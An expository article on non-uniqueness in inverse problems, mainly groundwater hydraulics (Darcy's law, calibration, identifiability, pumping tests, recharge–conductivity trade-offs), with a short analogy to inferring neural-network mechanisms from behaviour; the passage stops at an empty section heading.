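# Non-uniqueness in inverse modelling: what aquifer heads reveal about hydraulic properties, and what a model's behaviour reveals about its internals

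## Aquifers, neural networks and the inverse problem

Inverse modelling means estimating a system's hidden properties from observations of its effects. The result is non-unique when more than one set of properties would explain the same observations. Hydrogeologists face this problem because they can measure water levels in wells far more easily than they can measure the sediment and rock between the wells. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same kind of problem when they try to infer what happens inside a network from its answers.

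### Groundwater and hydraulic head

Rain that soaks into the ground passes through soil and rock whose pores hold both air and water. Deeper down, water fills every pore, and the top of this saturated zone is the water table. An aquifer is a body of saturated sand, gravel or rock that yields usable amounts of water to a well. The water table is the upper surface of an unconfined aquifer. A confined aquifer lies beneath a layer that conducts water poorly, such as clay, and its water is under pressure.

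Water that enters an aquifer from above is called recharge. *General Facts and Concepts About Ground Water*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives recharge rates ranging from a tiny fraction to about half of average annual precipitation. The water then moves slowly towards springs, streams, lakes or the sea. One foot a day is fast for groundwater, and some of it moves only a foot in ten years.

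An observation well has a short opening at a chosen depth, and water rises inside it to a level that shows the hydraulic head at the opening. Head is the elevation of the opening plus the height of the water above it. If the opening is 20 metres above sea level and the water stands 15 metres above the opening, the head is 35 metres. Head measures the energy of the groundwater at that point, and groundwater flows from high head to low. Pumping a well lowers the head around it, and this fall in head is called drawdown.

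According to the USGS, wells are the main way to observe the subsurface directly. Drillers can collect samples from them and hydrogeologists can run tests in them, but each well gives information only about the area around it, and the ability of earth materials to transmit water varies by orders of magnitude.

### Darcy's law and the flow equation

The basic rule of groundwater flow dates from 1856, when the engineer Henry Darcy was working on sand filters for the water supply of Dijon. Darcy ran water through columns of sand, changing the sand, the dimensions of the column and the force driving the water. The result, in the notation of the Groundwater Project's *Darcy's Law*, a chapter of an online textbook, is

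Q = −K A (h₂ − h₁) / ΔL

Here Q is the volume of water that flows per unit of time, A is the cross-sectional area, and h₁ and h₂ are the heads at two points a distance ΔL apart along the flow. The minus sign makes Q positive in the direction of falling head. K is the hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water moves through the material. If a body of sand is 100 metres wide and 30 metres thick, has a conductivity of 15 metres a day, and the head falls by 2 metres over 1,000 metres, the law gives a flow of 90 cubic metres a day.

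Darcy could calculate K because he could measure both the flow and the heads in his apparatus. In the field, hydrogeologists can measure heads in scattered wells but can seldom measure the flow through the aquifer.

To compute heads across a whole aquifer, hydrogeologists combine Darcy's law with a water budget. For any small piece of aquifer, inflow minus outflow must equal the change in the amount stored. Where water moves mainly sideways, this gives the flow equation

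∇·(T ∇h) + R − W = S ∂h/∂t

The transmissivity T is the hydraulic conductivity multiplied by the aquifer's thickness, and ∇h is the slope of the head surface. The first term is the net flow of water into a spot from its surroundings. R is recharge, and W is the rate at which wells pump water out, both per unit of area. On the right, ∂h/∂t is the rate at which head rises, and the storativity S is the volume of water an aquifer releases, per unit of area, when the head falls by one unit. Their product is the rate at which water goes into storage.

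A confined aquifer has less water available from storage than an unconfined one, so the same pumping at first lowers its heads much further and over a much larger area. This difference fades as the system approaches equilibrium. Once heads stop changing, the right-hand side is zero, and hydrogeologists call the flow steady.

The equation has a single solution only if the conditions at the edges of the modelled area are specified. A boundary condition fixes either the head along an edge, as a lake of known level does, or the flow across it, which is zero at impermeable rock. If heads change over time, the modeller also has to specify the initial heads. *Uniqueness, scale, and resolution issues in groundwater model parameter identification* (Yeh, Mao and colleagues, 2015) points out that this information is rarely complete for real sites. The modeller has to assume the missing part, and different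 assumptions give different heads.

A thought experiment in *Darcy's Law*, another Groundwater Project chapter (Cohen and Cherry, 2020), shows how much the interpretation of heads depends on the boundaries. Water flows through a sand-filled cylinder, and two tubes show the head at two points. An observer who cannot see how the cylinder tilts can infer that the water has some horizontal movement, but not whether it also rises or falls, because the cylinder's walls set the direction of flow and the two water levels are compatible with many tilts.

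### Calibration

A groundwater model applies the flow equation to a particular place. The modeller first chooses a structure, which includes the aquifer's extent, layers and boundaries and how finely to divide it. MODFLOW, a USGS program, splits the aquifer into cells and computes one head for each, so the choice of cell size can affect the results. Reilly and Harbaugh (2004), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Ground-Water Flow Models*, simulated two pumping wells about 60 metres apart. With cells 90 metres wide, both wells fell into one cell and were simulated as a single well pumping at twice the rate. Cells 30 metres wide kept them separate. The two versions gave nearly identical drawdown more than about 150 metres from the wells but quite different drawdown close to them.

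Structure also determines how many numbers must be estimated. Conductivity can differ at every point, so there are in principle infinitely many unknowns, but only a few observations. Hill (1998), in *Methods and Guidelines for Effective Model Calibration*, ranks this mismatch among the greatest challenges modellers face. Modellers usually get around it by making an assumption, for instance that transmissivity is uniform within each of a handful of zones. This leaves a short list of parameters, which Hill writes as b.

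Calibration then proceeds by trial. The modeller guesses values for the parameters, computes the heads that follow from them and compares these with the measured heads. A weighted sum of squares measures the misfit:

Φ(b) = Σᵢ ωᵢ (yᵢ − yᵢ′(b))²

In this formula yᵢ is the i-th observation, yᵢ′(b) is the value the model computes for it, and ωᵢ is a weight that reflects how much the modeller trusts the measurement. The weight is commonly one divided by the square of the measurement's standard error. Suppose the model misses one head by 0.2 metres, with a standard error of 0.1 metres, and another by 0.5 metres, with a standard error of 0.5 metres. The first miss adds 4 to the sum and the second, though larger in metres, adds only 1. Observations other than heads, such as the flow into a stream, can enter the same sum. Hill also adds similar terms for prior information, which penalise parameter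 values that differ from independent estimates.

The modeller then changes the parameters to reduce Φ, recomputes the heads and repeats. Many modellers do this by hand. Automatic methods calculate how each computed value responds to a small change in each parameter, assume those responses are linear and solve for the parameter change that would minimise the misfit under that assumption. Because the responses are not exactly linear, the program has to repeat the calculation from the new parameter values.

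Hill's example is a pumping test in which a well removes about 33 litres a second. The drawdown measured 53 metres away grows from 0.52 metres after 8 minutes to 1.09 metres after 82 minutes. The Theis equation, a standard formula for drawdown around a well, is fitted to these measurements to estimate the transmissivity (T) and the storage coefficient (S). From a poor first guess, the full step to the solution of the linearised model would make T negative, which is physically impossible, so the program takes only part of the step. Such calculations usually converge within five iterations or twice the number of parameters, whichever is greater.

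A model can fit the data closely and still be wrong. If the best-fitting values look unreasonable given other knowledge, Reilly and Harbaugh take this as a possible sign that the model's structure is wrong, and calibration, in their broader sense of the word, includes revising that structure. Reasonable values don't guarantee a correct model either, because many choices of input values may produce similar steady-state simulations, as the State of Michigan's guidance, *groundwater modeling calibration*, cautions.

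### What people do with the fitted model

People usually fit a model to learn something they cannot read directly from the measured heads. A water authority may want to know how much it can pump before heads fall too far or a nearby stream loses too much water. The eventual drawdown depends on how readily the aquifer and its confining layers transmit water, the pumping rate and the distance to the boundaries. Other users trace water back to the land where it entered the ground, or try to establish who is responsible for damage to an aquifer.

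The values of the hydraulic properties themselves matter when groundwater is contaminated, because they affect how fast a pollutant travels. Groundwater moves only through connected pores, so its average speed is the flow per unit of area divided by the share of the material that those pores occupy. For the body of sand described above, with a share of 0.13, the Groundwater Project calculates a speed of 0.23 metres a day. A pollutant moving at that speed would take about 12 years to travel a kilometre. With half the conductivity and the same slope of head, it would take about 24 years. The region covered by the Death Valley model in *Guidelines for model calibration and application to flow simulation* contains two sites of national significance where contaminants moving underground are a concern. Doubling or halving the arrival time could change what the authorities there need to do.

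### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, which here include the constants, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones on a large set of examples. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights and a more elaborate layout, but they also compute their outputs from weights and activations.

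A network with two units can show the difference between what a network does and how it does it. The first unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. For an input of 3, the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For −3, they are 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. The network's input–output behaviour is to return the absolute value of its input. Its mechanism is the sequence of steps that produces this value. One unit is active for positive inputs, the other is active for negative inputs, and the network adds their activations. Anyone can read the mechanism of a network this small off its weights, but someone who has all the weights of a large network is still far from understanding what they do together.

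People want to know about a network's internals because testing covers only some inputs. A network may answer correctly and behave well in every test, but rely on patterns or rules that lead it to give wrong answers or behave differently in new circumstances. Outsiders often have only the behaviour to study, because many companies let customers and independent researchers send inputs and receive outputs but keep the weights on their own computers. Some developers publish their weights, and companies can always inspect their own.

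### Forward and inverse problems

A forward problem is to compute effects from causes, and an inverse problem is to infer causes from observed effects. For an aquifer, the forward problem is to compute heads from known properties, boundaries and pumping. Calibration is an attempt at the inverse problem. Running a neural network solves its forward problem, which is to compute outputs from known weights and inputs. The inverse problem is to infer the system's weights, mechanism or goals from its outputs.

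*Identification of aquifer heterogeneity through inverse methods* (Ackerer, Carrera and Delay, 2023) uses the discovery of Neptune as an example. Uranus did not move as calculated, so Urbain Le Verrier first looked for better parameter values in a model containing Uranus, Saturn, Jupiter and the Sun. He then added an unknown planet to the model and solved for its position and mass. An inverse problem can therefore have two kinds of unknowns, the parameter values and the model's structure. Hydrogeologists face both, as does anyone who studies a neural network without knowing its layout.

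In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions for a problem to be well-posed. A solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must depend continuously on the data, so that a slight change in a measurement does not make it jump. Inverse problems commonly fail at least one of these conditions. Ackerer and colleagues remark that even a unique and stable solution may not represent reality well.

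### Identifiability and two kinds of non-uniqueness

A property is identifiable from a given set of data if every parameter set that fits the data gives the same value for it. A property that is not identifiable from one set of measurements may be identifiable from another.

Suppose someone learns only that two numbers add up to 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7, 9 and 1, or any of infinitely many other pairs. Knowing the sum to twenty decimal places would not help identify them, because all these pairs have exactly the same sum. The sum is therefore identifiable, but the individual numbers are not. Non-uniqueness is exact when, as here, different parameter sets produce identical output, so measuring that output more precisely cannot distinguish them.

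Now suppose the person also learns the first number plus 1.001 times the second, which is 10.007 for 3 and 7 and 10.001 for 9 and 1. In principle, the two results together determine both numbers. But if the second result is rounded to the nearest whole number, it is 10 in both cases and does not help to distinguish them. This is practical non-uniqueness. The outputs differ, but by too little to tell apart with the available data, and a more precise reading of the same quantity would distinguish them.

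Jesús Carrera and Shlomo Neuman gave a mathematical test for identifiability in 1986, which Yeh and colleagues restate. It uses the Jacobian, a table with a row for each observation and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the change in that observation per small change in that parameter. The parameters are identifiable if the table's rank, the number of independent rows, equals the number of unknowns. This test detects exact non-uniqueness but can miss practical non-uniqueness. Knowing only the sum gives the single row (1, 1), which has rank one, so the two unknowns fail the test. The second clue adds the row (1, 1.001), which raises the rank to two, so they pass, even though the rows are so similar that a small rounding error ruins the answer.

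Hydrogeologists disagree about what counts as non-uniqueness. Yeh and colleagues keep the word "non-unique" for problems that lack necessary information, and regard noise, instability and low sensitivity as matters of solution technique. Others, whose work they discuss, see the low sensitivity of heads to conductivity as the main source of the difficulty. In either case, someone modelling a real aquifer may find that several parameter sets fit acceptably, which hydrologists call equifinality. But exact non-uniqueness calls for a different kind of measurement or an added assumption, whereas more or better measurements of the same kind can reduce practical non-uniqueness.

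Sparse wells are a common cause of practical non-uniqueness. Hansen, O'Malley and Hambleton (2025), in *Feature scale and identifiability*, studied how well heads and other measurements at a finite number of wells locate connected regions of high or low conductivity. They found that identification better than chance became possible when the regions were more than four times as large as the spacing between wells. Slow flow has a similar effect. Reilly and Harbaugh note that where little water flows, changing the conductivity does little to improve a model's match to the observations. The resulting uncertainty becomes a problem if someone proposes to pump there, because large amounts of water would then move through ground whose conductivity the calibration did not determine.

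The first question is which aquifer properties measured heads determine, and which assumptions or further measurements narrow the possible values of the others. The second is whether the same limits hold when people infer an AI system's weights, mechanisms or goals from its inputs and outputs, and whether access to its internals removes those limits. The two problems share a form, but the flow equation and a ReLU network are different mathematical objects, so a limit established for one has to be established separately for the other.

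## Different hydraulic properties that give identical heads

Some of the non-uniqueness in groundwater models would remain even with a perfect map of head, because the flow equation gives exactly the same heads for many different aquifers. These aquifers differ in how much water flows through them, so heads alone do not determine the flow.

### Recharge and transmissivity

Take a long strip of land between two parallel streams. Rain recharges the aquifer beneath it at a uniform rate R, and the water drains to both streams, which hold the head at h₀ along the edges. Let x be the distance from the midline, so that the streams lie at x = L and x = −L. If heads are steady, transmissivity is uniform and nobody pumps, the flow equation reduces to

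T d²h/dx² + R = 0

No water crosses the midline, because the two halves mirror each other. All the recharge that enters between the midline and x must therefore flow past x. Per metre of strip, that flow is Rx, and by Darcy's law it also equals −T dh/dx. The head falls towards the stream with a slope of Rx/T, and adding up the slope from the stream inwards gives

h(x) = h₀ + R(L² − x²)/(2T)

The heads form a mound that peaks at the midline. R and T enter the formula only as the ratio R/T, so the heads determine only that ratio.

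If L is 1,000 metres, recharge of 0.0005 metres a day and a transmissivity of 100 square metres a day give a mound 2.5 metres high. Doubling both, to 0.001 and 200, gives the same height. The heads are also the same everywhere else in the two aquifers, such as halfway to the stream, where they are 1.875 metres above stream level. But each metre of stream receives 0.5 cubic metres of water a day from this side in the first aquifer and 1.0 in the second. A water authority deciding how much it could safely pump could not tell from the heads which of these two supplies it had.

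The same ambiguity arises in more complicated layouts. In the steady flow equation, ∇·(T∇h) + R − W = 0, each term contains exactly one of T, R and the pumping rate W, so multiplying all three by the same number leaves the equation true for the same heads. Fixed-head and no-flow boundary conditions also still hold. Only a known nonzero flow can rule out the multiplied values. If someone gauges the stream and finds that it gains 0.5 cubic metres a day per metre from one side, then R must be 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005 metres a day, and T must be 100.

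Modellers run into this ambiguity in practice. *Request for Assistance with PEST++ Identifiability and Parameter Bound Issues* (Kumar, 2026), a post to a forum for MODFLOW users, describes a two-layer model with 51 head observations. Its 11 adjustable parameters were four conductivities and a recharge multiplier for each of seven periods. Calibration pushed the parameters to the limits Kumar had set. All four conductivities fell to half their starting values, while recharge rose to 75 times its starting value in three periods and fell to half in the other four. The Jacobian passed Carrera and Neuman's rank test, with a rank of 11 for 11 unknowns, but the correlation between the upper layer's horizontal conductivity and recharge in the second period was still 0.997.

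Richard Winston, another forum member, replied that heads alone give at best the ratio of recharge to conductivity, and that Kumar needed some other type of observation. This limit holds exactly for steady flow with no known flux. It may not fully explain Kumar's results, because the model's heads had a root-mean-square error of almost 12 metres, which could also mean that the model's structure is faulty.

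### Conductivity along flow lines

Now remove the recharge and the wells, and let conductivity vary from place to place. Water enters the aquifer through some boundaries of fixed head and leaves through others, and the remaining edges are impermeable. Steady flow then obeys

∇·(K∇h) = 0

A flow line is the path water follows. In material that conducts water equally well in all directions, it runs in the direction in which head falls most steeply. A stream tube is a bundle of neighbouring flow lines, and water moves along the tube but never through its sides.

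Choose any positive function c that keeps a single value along each flow line, though the value may differ from one flow line to the next. Replace K by cK. The product rule gives

∇·(cK∇h) = c ∇·(K∇h) + K ∇c·∇h

The first term on the right is zero because h solves the original equation. The second is zero because ∇c·∇h measures how c changes in the direction of the head gradient, which is along the flow line, where c is constant. The original heads also satisfy the new problem's boundary conditions, since the fixed heads are the same and no water crosses the impermeable edges. They therefore solve the new problem. The flow equation has only one solution for given properties and boundaries, so models with conductivity K and cK compute exactly the same heads.

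For example, two lakes 1,000 metres apart might have levels of 12 and 10 metres, with two bands of sand side by side between them, each running from one lake to the other. If both bands have a conductivity of 10 metres a day, the head falls evenly by 2 metres between the lakes. If one band instead has a conductivity of 50, the head still falls evenly in both. The two bands have the same head at any given distance from the lakes, so no water flows between them, and the heads in observation wells would be the same as before. But five times as much water flows through the more conductive band. If pores occupy a fifth of the sand, a pollutant crosses that band in about five and a half years instead of 27.

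In this example c has two values, one for each band. In general it can differ on every flow line, so even a complete head map leaves a whole function undetermined.

The map does contain information about conductivity within each tube. The same amount of water passes every cross-section of a stream tube, so where the tube keeps its width and thickness but the head falls twice as steeply, the conductivity must be half as large. To make this exact, treat the head as known and the conductivity as the unknown. The flow equation becomes

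∇h·∇K + K ∇²h = 0

This is a first-order equation for K, and it can be solved along one flow line at a time. If s is distance along the line and K(0) is the conductivity where the line starts, then

K(s) = K(0) exp(−∫₀ˢ ∇²h / (∂h/∂s) ds′)

The head map supplies everything inside the exponential. It does not supply K(0), and each flow line has its own.

The remedy is to measure the missing value. Yeh and colleagues recount that R. William Nelson proved in 1960 that the conductivity of a three-dimensional aquifer in steady flow is unique if the head is known everywhere and the conductivity is known at one point in every stream tube. In *Conditions for Determining Areal Permeability Distribution by Calculation*, Nelson applied the result to W. D. Kruger's method for calculating the permeability of underground reservoirs, the rock's own contribution to conductivity, from measured pressures. Nelson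 warned that computed and measured pressures could agree well while the computed permeability was wrong. The known permeabilities must lie on a line, or a series of lines, that crosses the whole region and passes through every stream tube. Ten measurements along one tube would not be enough, because nine would repeat what the head map already determines and the neighbouring tubes would still have no value.

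Moreles, Vázquez and Avila (2004), in *The differential system method for parameter identification*, call the approach mathematically viable but impractical, because hydrogeologists seldom know the transmissivity along such a line.

A measured flow can sometimes replace the line. Frind and Pinder (1973), in *Galerkin solution of the inverse problem for aquifer transmissivity*, restated Nelson's condition in terms of flux and found that the known discharge of a well may satisfy it. In the simplest case, all the flow lines end at the well. If transmissivity does not change abruptly there, every stream tube has the same transmissivity at its end. The discharge and the slope of the head around the well determine that value.

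Changing the direction of flow also helps. Suppose a hydrogeologist has complete head maps for two different steady flows through the same aquifer, produced, for instance, by different heads along its edges. Any multiplier c that leaves both maps unchanged must be constant along the flow lines of each flow. If the two sets of lines cross everywhere, c must be the same throughout the aquifer, so knowing the transmissivity at one point determines it everywhere else. *A New Method for the Identification of Distributed Transmissivities* (Giudici, Morossi and colleagues, 1995) turns this result into a numerical procedure.

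Moreles and colleagues extended this approach to unconfined aquifers and tested it on simulated heads from five moments, starting from one known conductivity. Their estimate was wrong by 10 to 20 per cent at most of the 49 interior points, and at two it was negative, which is impossible. Those two points were at the end of the longest calculation paths, along which small errors in the slope of the head had accumulated.

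### Pumping tests

Steady heads contain no information about storativity, because S multiplies the rate of change of head, which is zero. Heads that change over time depend on S, but the ambiguity of scale remains, because the same heads still satisfy the full flow equation when T, S, R and W are all multiplied by the same number.

Stallman, in *Variable Discharge Without Vertical Leakage*, works through a case without a well. A long, straight stream borders an aquifer, and its level suddenly drops by an amount s₀. After time t, the drawdown at distance x from the stream is

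s = s₀ erfc(u), where u² = x²S/(4Tt)

Here erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as u grows. T and S enter only through S/T, so no number of observation wells can separate them. The flow out of the aquifer depends instead on their product, with each metre of stream gaining s₀√(ST/πt) from one side. If the stream drops by 1 metre, an aquifer with T = 100 square metres a day and S = 0.1 has the same drawdown everywhere and at all times as one with T = 200 and S = 0.2. After ten days, however, each metre of stream gains 0.56 cubic metres a day from the first aquifer and 1.13 from the second. As Stallman notes, combining the ratio from the heads with the product from the measured flow determines both properties.

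Yeh and colleagues confirmed the same pattern by simulating flow through a uniform column with a known conductivity and specific storage (storativity per unit of thickness), then trying many other pairs of values to see which reproduced the simulated heads. With only fixed heads at the boundaries, all the pairs that worked had the same ratio, and using heads from other places and times gave the same pairs. When the researchers instead specified the flux into one end, each head gave a different curve of acceptable pairs, and the curves all crossed at a single point, the true pair.

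A pumping test provides a flux that people can measure directly, because the water comes out of a pipe. The standard formula for interpreting one, which Hill fitted in the calibration example, comes from Theis (1935), in *The Relation Between the Lowering of the Piezometric Surface and the Rate*. Groundwater flow obeys the same mathematics as the conduction of heat, with head in place of temperature. Theis, with help from the mathematician C. I. Lubin, adapted the known solution for a line that draws heat out of a plate at a steady rate. If a well pumps at rate Q, the drawdown at distance r after time t is

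s = Q/(4πT) · W(u), where u = r²S/(4Tt)

W(u), called the well function, is an integral with tabulated values:

W(u) = ∫ᵤ^∞ (e^(−y)/y) dy = −0.5772 − ln u + u − u²/(2·2!) + …

(This W is a function, not the pumping rate W in the flow equation.) The formula assumes a uniform aquifer of unlimited extent, a very narrow well through the aquifer's full thickness, and water that leaves storage the moment the head falls.

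Suppose a well pumps 1,000 cubic metres a day from an aquifer with T = 500 square metres a day and S = 0.0001. At 100 metres from the well after one day, u is 10,000 × 0.0001/(4 × 500 × 1), or 0.0005. W(u) is then 7.02 and Q/(4πT) is 0.159 metres, so the drawdown is about 1.12 metres.

Doubling Q, T and S together leaves S/T unchanged, and therefore u, and it leaves Q/T unchanged too. The drawdown is still 1.12 metres, and it is also the same as before at every other distance and time. Someone who had a perfect record of drawdown but did not know the pumping rate could not tell whether the well was taking 1,000 cubic metres a day from the first aquifer or 2,000 from the second.

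The drawdowns alone determine only the ratios S/T and Q/T, so the inverse calculation needs the pumping rate Q to find T and S separately. After a tenth of a day the drawdown at the same spot is 0.75 metres, and over the rest of the day it grows by a factor of 1.49. The factor Q/(4πT) cancels out of this comparison, so the growth depends only on the shape of the well function. A growth factor of 1.49 between those two times corresponds to u = 0.0005 at one day, which gives S/T. Putting that u back into the formula gives Q/T = 2 metres. The meter on the well gives Q = 1,000, so T = 500 and S = 0.0001.

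Theis noted that any two drawdowns, from different places or times, are enough for this calculation, but advised taking more in case the aquifer is not uniform. Theis tested the equation on L. K. Wenzel's measurements from the Platte Valley in Nebraska. After 48 hours of pumping, the computed drawdowns closely matched the observed ones, with a permeability and a storage value within one per cent of those Wenzel had found by other methods. Theis remarked that the match could be treated as a calculation of drawdown from the aquifer's properties or of the properties from the drawdown. After 24 hours of pumping the agreement was poor, probably because water was still draining out of the sediment above the falling water table, which violates the last assumption. Knowing the flux therefore fixes the scale of the properties, but the equation's other assumptions may still fail.

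An older method works with wells that have pumped for so long that nearby drawdowns have settled. *Theory of Aquifer Tests*, a US Geological Survey manual, gives Günther Thiem's formula of 1906 in the form

T = Q ln(r₂/r₁) / (2π(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the drawdowns at distances r₁ and r₂. In the aquifer above, wells at 10 and 100 metres would differ in drawdown by 0.73 metres. Here too the drawdowns give only Q/T until someone measures Q, and storativity has dropped out of the formula altogether.

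Each of these ambiguities is an unknown multiplier on the flow, and a known flow removes it. A uniform strip or a pumping test in a uniform aquifer has one multiplier, so one measured flow is enough. In steady flow without sources, each stream tube has its own multiplier, so the hydrogeologist needs a flow or a conductivity for each tube, or an assumption about how the multipliers are related.

### When recharge and conductivity both vary

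Recharge and conductivity both vary from place to place in a real aquifer, so a change in one can offset a change in the other in many more ways. Suppose transmissivity in the strip between two streams rises steadily from 100 square metres a day at the midline to 200 at the streams. The mound keeps exactly the same shape if recharge rises from 0.0005 metres a day at the midline to 0.0015 at the streams. Measuring the flow into the streams would rule out this combination, but not others with the same total recharge.

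Erdal and Cirpka (2016), in *Joint inference of groundwater-recharge and hydraulic-conductivity fields from head data*, proved that such a substitute always exists. Let T and R be the true fields and h the heads they produce. Choose any other transmissivity field T′, and let f = ln(T/T′). The steady heads stay exactly the same if recharge becomes

R′ = e^(−f) R + T′ ∇f·∇h

The first term rescales the true recharge. The second adds or removes water wherever the ratio of the two transmissivities changes along the slope of the head. If heads vary over time, the storage coefficient must also change to e^(−f) S. An arbitrary change in recharge cannot always be matched by a change in conductivity, because the conductivity required might be negative.

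Erdal and Cirpka illustrated the formula with a square block of material, 100 times less conductive than its surroundings, in an aquifer where the head drops from 50 metres in the west to 8 metres in the east. Water mostly flows around the block, and the head falls steeply inside it. They then removed the block by making the conductivity uniform, and changed the recharge according to the formula. The heads stayed the same. Keeping the steep fall in head where the block had been now required a large flow through that area, so the new recharge field had strong sources along the block's former upstream edge and strong sinks along its former downstream edge. The two aquifers had quite different velocities and would carry a pollutant differently.

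Few modellers would accept a recharge map with a thin square frame of sources and sinks in it. A conventional calibration could not produce one, because nobody would draw a recharge zone in that shape. The danger is greater with methods that estimate a value for every cell, because the fields can then take almost any form. Erdal and Cirpka therefore tested whether such a method could recover both fields from heads in a synthetic aquifer, where they knew the true fields.

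The aquifer was unconfined, with a river along its southern edge and five pumping wells. The true conductivity and recharge fields were uncorrelated. Both had long patches, but the recharge patches were longer and ran in a different direction. The researchers simulated a year of flow and took daily heads from 45 observation wells, with a measurement error of 1 centimetre.

Their method, the ensemble Kalman filter, starts with a large set of candidate fields, here 2,000, drawn at random from a prior. The prior is a statistical description of what the modeller expects the fields to look like. The filter runs the flow model for every candidate and compares the computed heads with the observed ones. It then adjusts each candidate, using the correlations between properties and heads across the whole set, and repeats the process as new observations come in. Erdal and Cirpka used the observations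 from day 50 to day 300 to adjust the candidates, and kept the last 65 days to test the forecasts. One well began pumping only as the test period started, so the forecasts were tested under pumping conditions that the earlier observations did not include.

They compared three priors. The first was correct, with the same statistics as the true fields. The second drew a random patch direction for each candidate. The third was wrong because it swapped the patch directions and lengths of recharge and conductivity. The table shows the typical error in head at the observation wells, as a multiple of the measurement error. The first number in each cell is for the fitting period and the second is for the forecast.

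| Fields estimated | Correct prior | Random directions | Swapped prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge only | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 1.9 |
| Conductivity only | 1.2 / 4.7 | 0.9 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 13.6 |
| Both | 1.9 / 4.6 | 2.7 / 7.6 | 3.7 / 12.2 |

When the filter had the true conductivity and estimated only recharge, all three priors led to an acceptable recharge field, because the heads contained enough information to correct a wrong prior. Estimating conductivity alone was harder, and the swapped prior produced a conductivity field that looked nothing like the true one.

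When both fields were unknown, the correct prior led to reasonable estimates of both. Random directions gave a poor recharge field and a blurred conductivity field. With the swapped prior, the estimated recharge field came to resemble the true conductivity field, and still did after 250 days of observations. A modeller would have had no obvious reason to reject that recharge map, because it had the kind of pattern the prior had led them to expect.

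With the swapped prior, the typical error was under 4 centimetres during the fitting period, so there was little sign that it would rise to about 12 in the forecast. Across the whole aquifer, the forecast errors were about 2.4 times as large as the spread of the 2,000 candidates implied. The two wrong fields partly compensated for each other, since estimating both gave a slightly better forecast than estimating conductivity alone with the same prior. Erdal and Cirpka caution against giving much weight to the exact figures, some of which changed noticeably when they repeated the runs with different random numbers, but the errors stayed of the same order.

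Recharge and conductivity could not substitute for each other exactly in this experiment, because Erdal and Cirpka kept storage and the seasonal course of recharge at their true values, and an exact substitute would have had to change both. The model also specified the pumping rates, which should have fixed the overall scale of the flow. Erdal and Cirpka stress that the false prior caused the original error. The heads did not correct it because a false recharge pattern could produce nearly the same heads as the missing conductivity pattern.

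Many measurements of flux or conductivity inside the aquifer would make the prior matter much less, but Erdal and Cirpka consider them unrealistic in most field studies. They suggest building a better prior from information that does not depend on the heads being fitted. Drilling logs and pumping tests give rough estimates of conductivity, and land-use and soil maps indicate where recharge should be high or low. Erdal and Cirpka also criticise a common way of testing estimation methods, in which researchers generate many random fields, treat one as the truth and start the filter from the rest. This guarantees a correct prior, so a method can do well in the test and still fail on a real aquifer, where nobody knows the right statistics in advance.

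## Sparse and noisy heads, and the cost of choosing one answer

The previous section assumed complete, exact head maps, but hydrogeologists have only readings from a limited number of wells, and each reading has some error. Aquifers can differ in many ways that leave those readings unchanged or change them by less than the error. A modeller who needs a single set of properties therefore has to add assumptions, and those assumptions affect the model's forecasts.

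### One well between two zones

Suppose water flows steadily through two zones of equal length and cross-section, one after the other. The head is 10 metres at the upstream end and 0 at the downstream end, and the only observation well stands where the zones meet. The same amount of water passes through both zones, so Darcy's law gives K₁(10 − h) = K₂h, where h is the head in the well. Solving for h gives

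h = 10 K₁/(K₁ + K₂)

The head depends only on the ratio K₁/K₂, which equals h/(10 − h). A reading of 8 metres implies a ratio of 4, but the conductivities could be 4 and 1 metres a day or 400 and 100. As with recharge and transmissivity, only a measured flow could determine the actual values.

Conductivity varies by orders of magnitude, so modellers usually estimate its logarithm. The formula then becomes

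h = 10/(1 + e^(−(ln K₁ − ln K₂)))

Adding the same number to ln K₁ and ln K₂ leaves the head unchanged. On a chart with the two logarithms as axes, the parameter sets that fit a given reading form a straight line in the null direction, (1, 1). A more accurate reading would locate the line more precisely but not show where on it the true aquifer lies.

The ratio is identifiable, but a small error in the reading can make the estimate badly wrong. If the true ratio is 100, the head in the well is 9.90 metres. A reading 0.1 metres too low gives a ratio of about 49. A reading 0.1 metres too high gives no finite ratio, because the water would have to cross the first zone without losing head. If the true ratio is 1, the head is 5 metres, and the same two errors give ratios of 0.96 and 1.04. The errors matter more when the ratio is 100 because the head drops by only about 0.1 metres across the highly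 conductive first zone, so the error is about as large as the drop that determines the ratio.

By Hadamard's definition, a problem is well posed if a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data. These conditions help to separate the difficulties here. No solution exists for a reading of 10 metres or more. At any lower reading, the two conductivities are not unique. Their ratio depends continuously on the reading, but it changes faster and faster as the reading approaches 10 metres, so the estimate is unstable in practice.

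Conductivity estimates do not depend continuously on the heads when they are calculated at every point of a head map. Suppose the head falls by 2 metres per kilometre and the map contains a ripple 1 millimetre in amplitude and 5 metres long. The ripple changes the local slope by up to 63 per cent. If the flow is the same everywhere, conductivity is inversely proportional to the slope, so the estimates range from 0.6 to 2.7 times the true value. A ripple with a tenth of the amplitude and a tenth of the length has the same effect, so reducing the error in the heads does not necessarily reduce the error in the conductivity. Groundwater flow also evens out small disturbances, so heads contain little information about small-scale variations in conductivity, as Ackerer and colleagues explain.

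For a long time hydrologists did not distinguish between these problems. Some blamed meaningless calibration results on non-uniqueness, others blamed instability, and some concluded that the inverse problem was unsolvable. Carrera and Neuman (1986), in *Estimation of Aquifer Parameters Under Transient and Steady State Conditions*, defined uniqueness, identifiability and stability separately. They also showed that several of the test problems behind the pessimistic conclusions were ill-posed, which made it doubtful that those conclusions held in general.

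The two-zone example shows why the distinction matters for fieldwork. Measuring the flow removes the non-uniqueness, and Darcy's law then gives both conductivities. The second zone's conductivity is now accurate to about one per cent, because it depends on a head drop of 9.9 metres. The first zone's depends on a drop of only 0.1 metres, so a head reading 0.1 metres too low still halves it, and one 0.1 metres too high still leaves no finite value. Only a more accurate head reading would improve the first zone's estimate.

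### The null space

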